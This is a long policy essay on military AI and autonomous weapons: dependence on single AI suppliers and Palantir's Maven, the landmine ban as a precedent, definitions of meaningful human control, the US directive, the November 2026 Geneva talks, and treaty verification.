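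Michael thought it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He argued that AI companies overtake one another so often that the military could be left with an inferior product. With several models, it could switch to a better one and would be less exposed to any one company's terms.

This addresses dependence on one model only if another can do the same job at short notice. Michael said the new models have different strengths for different missions. If one unit builds all its workflows on Grok and another builds all of its on ChatGPT, the Pentagon has two suppliers, but each unit still depends on one. Using several models also offers little protection against mistakes they share, such as misreading the same outdated report.

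They also do not reduce the military's dependence on Palantir. The company owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Whichever language model Maven uses, the platform holds the data and the tools that turn it into possible targets. The Pentagon has shown that it can replace a model in Maven, but it has not tried to replace Maven.

Toh and Mullins therefore want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee important parts of its AI systems, above all the data that models learn from and analyse. They would still let it buy commercial technology. Like Michael, they object to private companies having so much influence over the military, but they think buying from more companies would not solve the main problem.

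They acknowledge that their proposal would cost more at first and require experts whom the government would have to recruit and keep. The proposal is more convincing for data and platforms than for language models, which companies replace every few months at great expense. If the military controlled its data and could read it without Palantir's software, it could switch platforms more cheaply. But public ownership alone would not return any decision to a person, since a government platform could propose just as many targets.

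### Making a model replaceable

Engineers can make a model easier to replace by keeping it separate from the rest of the system. The platform sends requests in a standard form, and a small piece of software translates them for whichever model is in use. Developers store prompts and data where the military can reach them, and keep a set of test questions with known answers to compare a new model with the old one. US law already requires a similar approach for major new weapons programmes where feasible, so that engineers can replace one part without redesigning the rest.

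The military could also keep a second model certified and ready. This is worth paying for if

yearly chance of a forced change × money saved when it happens > yearly cost of staying ready.

Suppose replacing a model without preparation costs $100 million in rebuilding and lost work, replacing it with preparation costs $30 million, and keeping a second model ready costs $10 million a year. Preparation then saves $70 million per forced change, so it is worth the money if the chance of one is more than about 14 percent a year. Maven lost Google in 2018 and Claude in 2026, which is two losses in about nine years, or 22 percent a year. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and Google supplied image recognition rather than a language model, but they suggest that such breaks are common enough to plan for.

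Hegseth's January AI strategy called for the military to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. That would make it much easier to leave a supplier, but it would give testers little time to find out how a new model handles unclear images or conflicting reports. Testers could run longer trials of software that proposes targets than of software that summarises meetings.

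A backup model also means staff rarely have to work without any model, so their own skills may fade. The people who went back to Excel at least found out which queries they could still do by hand.

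## Rules on human control of weapons: the landmine ban, the US directive and the Geneva talks

Anthropic's contract terms kept only its own model out of autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could buy another company's. A treaty can stop a state from using a weapon, whoever supplies it. The closest precedent is the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. A soldier decides where to bury a mine, but the victim sets it off, perhaps decades later, without anyone deciding then whether to attack.

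### What the landmine ban took back

The treaty bans mines designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not ban similar explosives that a soldier fires by hand. The American Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls, is legal if a soldier watches the area and triggers it, but illegal with a tripwire. In effect, the ban returned the decision to fire to a person and let armies keep the explosive. The ban does not cover mines designed for vehicles to set off.

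Members had four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear mines already in the ground, though many have needed extensions to finish clearing. They have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Clearing mines from the ground is much slower and more expensive than destroying stored ones. According to an often-quoted UN estimate from the 1990s, a mine that cost as little as $3 to make cost $300 to $1,000 to remove. Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the campaign for the ban, counted 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024 by mines and other explosives left over from war. About 90 percent of those whose status was known were civilians.

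The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas never joined.

### What made the ban possible

Governments first tried to deal with landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996, the members agreed only on tighter restrictions. That October, Canada invited willing states to return 14 months later to sign a complete ban. These states wrote the treaty in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean border, and dropped out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

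Leaving the CCW removed the veto, but states also had to be willing to give up the weapon. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a 1996 study by a retired British brigadier for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reviewed 26 conflicts and found none in which these mines had played a major part in the outcome. Most of the states that signed had no hostile army at their border and lost little by giving up mines, even if Russia and China kept theirs, so they faced no prisoner's dilemma.

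### Why states bordering Russia left

That changed for some members after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines across much of the front. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, because the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed, after its parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Before the withdrawals, the treaty had 166 members, including these five.

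Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine ban. Its foreign minister argued that leaving would make it easier for armies elsewhere to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 km long and Finland's is more than 1,300 km, so mines would be more useful to Finland.

A member of the landmine ban treaty can leave with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it must stay until the war ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has a reason to leave early. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced it was "suspending" the treaty. The text does not mention suspension, and several members objected.

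Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines by 2016, and replacing them takes time and money. But landmines are simple to make, and Finnish and Lithuanian officials were planning new production within months of deciding to leave the ban. The ban had lasted a quarter of a century without Russia, but governments on Russia's border decided to leave once they thought they might need mines to slow an invasion.

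### Three accounts of meaningful human control

A ban on autonomous weapons would need to define how much of the decision a person must keep. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The people responsible would need to know about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why the system had proposed the target. A person would have to start the attack with a deliberate action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result. Article 36 later added that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not count as control.

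In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person to approve each action. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. A drone sent to attack an army truck would meet this condition only if it held fire when the truck turned out to be an ambulance. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

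In 2021 the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and on any that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, how long and over how large an area they operate, and how many attacks they make. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require human supervisors who can intervene in time.

The three accounts lead to different judgments about real weapons.

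| | Article 36 | Tracking and tracing | ICRC limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Fails, because nobody knows who will set it off | Fails, because it reacts the same way to a soldier and a child | Banned, because it targets people |
| Patriot in automatic mode against missiles | Unclear, because the crew starts the mode but not each shot | Can pass if the crew understands the software's errors | Allowed, with supervision and other limits |
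| Lavender with a 20-second check | Fails, because the officer does not know why the name is on the list | Fails if nobody who understands its errors takes responsibility | Not covered, because a person approves the strike |

Tracking and tracing best explain why a human approval can be meaningless, but they would be difficult to apply as law. To judge tracking, an inspector would need to know how the software would behave in situations that nobody has tested. The ICRC's limits are easier to write into a treaty and to check, but they don't cover systems like Lavender. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November 18, during the latest Geneva talks, still described its aim with the broader phrase "meaningful human control".

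### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012, the US military's Directive 3000.09 has required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded mines, which would otherwise come close to meeting its definition of an autonomous weapon.

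Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the United States told other governments in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and where it operates.

The United States also argued for "judgment" over "control". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it pointed out that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment by approving each proposed strike by reflex. Officers described using Lavender in much the same way. But a commander can also think carefully before launching a weapon and then be unable to stop it when the situation changes, so a sound rule would require both judgment and control.

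The directive is more specific about engineering. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from the operator. Operators must have controls that are easy to understand and a clear way to switch the weapon on and off. The limits on time and area resemble the ICRC's, except that the commander sets them.

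Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before full development and again before troops receive them. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review for "urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for it in seven years, or officials had waived it for any that did.

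The directive does not ban any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said when he presented the 2023 revision (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Allied armies use their own wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists "appropriate human oversight" in a British defence publication and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. All of these phrases leave a commander to work out how much oversight is enough.

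### Where the directive is unclear

Under the directive, a weapon is "semi-autonomous" only if it attacks individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The examples of such groups include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's article describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

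The answer determines who has made the decision. The commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists, so the software would have to decide which vehicles had been part of it. If the software picked a farmer's tractor, it would be hard to say that the commander had chosen that target.

### The order to revise it in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

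The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI. It calls for systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. This definition would allow a weapon to act first and a person to step in afterwards. The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, which is clearly a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

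The order makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that this places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Congress could still set its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July, but the rules need more than the panel's approval to become law.

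### The case for command instead of control

Some writers think that rules should require people to command autonomous weapons rather than control them. They compare this to the role of a general, who gives orders, sets limits on what soldiers may do and answers for the result without controlling each soldier's rifle.

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt (2023) developed this idea in *Meaningful Human Command*. She compared it to an advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they should get if they later cannot respond. A commander could draw up an "advance control directive" that authorises a weapon to take certain actions under certain conditions. The commander and legal advisers would have days to think about it, instead of the seconds available once an attack begins. The method could also help with missions so slow that a supervisor would stop paying attention.

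This fits missile defence well. Months before the 2003 invasion, someone considering Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles might have noticed that they were too broad. It also puts responsibility on senior people who had time to think, rather than on the operator who happened to be on duty.

But a soldier can recognise that an order no longer makes sense, for example because civilians have walked into the area, and can hold fire or ask for new instructions. A soldier can also face trial for carrying out a plainly illegal order. Software can only apply the conditions it has, and it may detect incorrectly whether they are met. Unlike a patient's directive, which mainly affects the patient, a commander's directive also puts other people at risk.

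Command in advance is therefore convincing only if the situation is unlikely to change in ways the commander did not foresee. A ship firing at missiles over open sea meets this condition much better than a drone searching a town. The ICRC's limits on time, area and targets would make Devitt's method safer, because less could change between the order and the attack.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

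States have discussed autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. The convention now has 128 members, which still decide by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and that year's review conference in Geneva was the obvious occasion to start negotiating one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so. They had wide support by the middle of the week, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. But the legal news site Jurist explained that the 98 include states that were only open to binding rules. A Reuters report published in The News International as *'Killer robots'* (2026) said that around 100 countries backed binding rules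 within a short time, which probably overstates how firm the support was.

The conference ended early on November 21 with a much weaker agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed.

| When | Proposed text |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" added as an alternative to "negotiate" |
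| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also reported that states had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the text should be legally binding, and any one of them can block it.

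Russia was the main obstacle. It held up the agenda on the first day, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules. The United States opposed a binding treaty and preferred voluntary rules, but diplomats distinguished its conduct from Russia's because its delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

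The position of some other powers is less clear. Bot Mutiny's summary lists European and NATO states among those willing to accept a new protocol, but says that Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Iran reportedly expressed support or willingness too, though they risked little by doing so while Russia was blocking a treaty. In 2018 China had proposed a very narrow definition, covering only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start, and few armies would want such a weapon.

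The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners called it watered down. It is a small step forward from the previous mandate, under which the experts had been working since 2023 on "a set of elements" of an instrument. They must now draft the instrument itself. But the states that wanted a treaty gave up the commitments to binding rules and to prohibitions that would have made the instrument a treaty.

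### Leaving Geneva, as with landmines

Some observers and former military officials now want states to negotiate elsewhere. The mine ban is the obvious model. States could also go through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide, and which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons within 15 months. The United States had suggested taking five years to work out a mandate.

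A treaty outside the CCW would probably be quicker and stricter, but Russia, Israel and the United States could stay out, as they did with the 1997 mine ban. Such a treaty could still influence them, since the mine ban made landmines harder to buy and more embarrassing to use, even for countries that never joined.

Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines because armies expect to gain much more from them. Jamming in Ukraine already pushes both sides to automate their drones. States far from any war would give up little by promising not to use such weapons, but states under threat might refuse to join a treaty, or might leave it when danger grew, as Finland left the landmine ban. They would have to give up less under a treaty that banned only weapons that target people and still allowed missile defences.

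### Whether anyone could check

Officials can count landmines and watch them being blown up, but an autonomous weapon may look exactly like one that waits for human approval. Just Security's article gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly find, track and attack targets on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. This restriction comes from the software settings and the user's procedures, so an inspector who took the drone apart might learn nothing about how an army uses it.

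Investigators also struggle to establish after an attack whether a weapon acted autonomously. In 2021 a UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer denied that the drone worked autonomously, and the dispute is still unresolved.

Some rules would be easier to check. A drone with no radio receiver cannot get approval during flight, and investigators can see that a receiver is missing, as they did after the Zaporizhzhia attack. But finding a receiver would not prove that anyone was using it.

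Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking records instead of weapons. An army would record what the operator saw and did during each attack, compute a short code called a hash from the recording, and give only the hash to an international body. Any later change to the recording would produce a different hash. If somebody alleged a violation, the army would hand over the recording, and inspectors would check it against the hash. The army could keep its other recordings secret.

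This would make a recording difficult to alter afterwards, but it would not stop an army from leaving an attack out of the records or staging a false recording at the time. Inspectors would need independent evidence of the attack, such as wreckage or satellite images, to notice that a record was missing.

They could also compare the number of attacks with the number of operators. The most attacks that people could have reviewed is

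operators × time available ÷ time needed for each decision.

If 30 operators each need two minutes per target, they can review at most 900 targets in an hour. If their unit attacked 3,000 targets in that hour, at least 2,100 did not get a two-minute review. This method would reveal large-scale automation but would miss a few drones that chose their own targets. It also requires knowing how many operators a unit has, which armies keep secret in wartime.

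The mine ban has worked without intrusive inspections. Members report on their stockpiles, and campaigners check those reports against evidence from the field. But mines leave injured people and minefields for outsiders to find. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons is a more worrying comparison. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining, partly in laboratories that could pass as civilian. Weapons software is even easier to hide. A treaty limiting it could still discourage open use and give soldiers a reason to refuse or report illegal orders, but a state that feared its rival was cheating would have little evidence to reassure it.

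### Weapons already in service

The mine ban set rules and deadlines for dealing with the weapons its members already had. The Geneva mandate calls only for "an instrument", so states that want existing weapons retired will have to get that requirement into the draft in 2027 or 2028, and then persuade Russia and the United States to accept it.

The US directive requires a way to switch a weapon off, and the Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Both provisions deal with malfunctions, and neither requires the military to give up a weapon that works as designed but leaves too little of the decision to a person. The June memorandum has a procedure for removing suppliers, with exceptions of no more than a year for companies that repeatedly break its policies, but no procedure for removing weapons.

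An army could cheaply return the decision to a person on many drones by installing software that requires an operator's approval before each attack, without replacing the aircraft. Drones without a receiver would need new hardware or would have to attack only targets that a person had chosen before launch. Older defensive systems, such as Patriot, could keep their automatic mode under an exemption for defense against incoming missiles.

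But an army could undo a software restriction just as easily. Finland had to give six months' notice before leaving the mine ban and then find new mines to replace the ones it had destroyed. An army that had only changed its drones' software could restore the old version overnight, and its enemy might not find out until the drones attacked.
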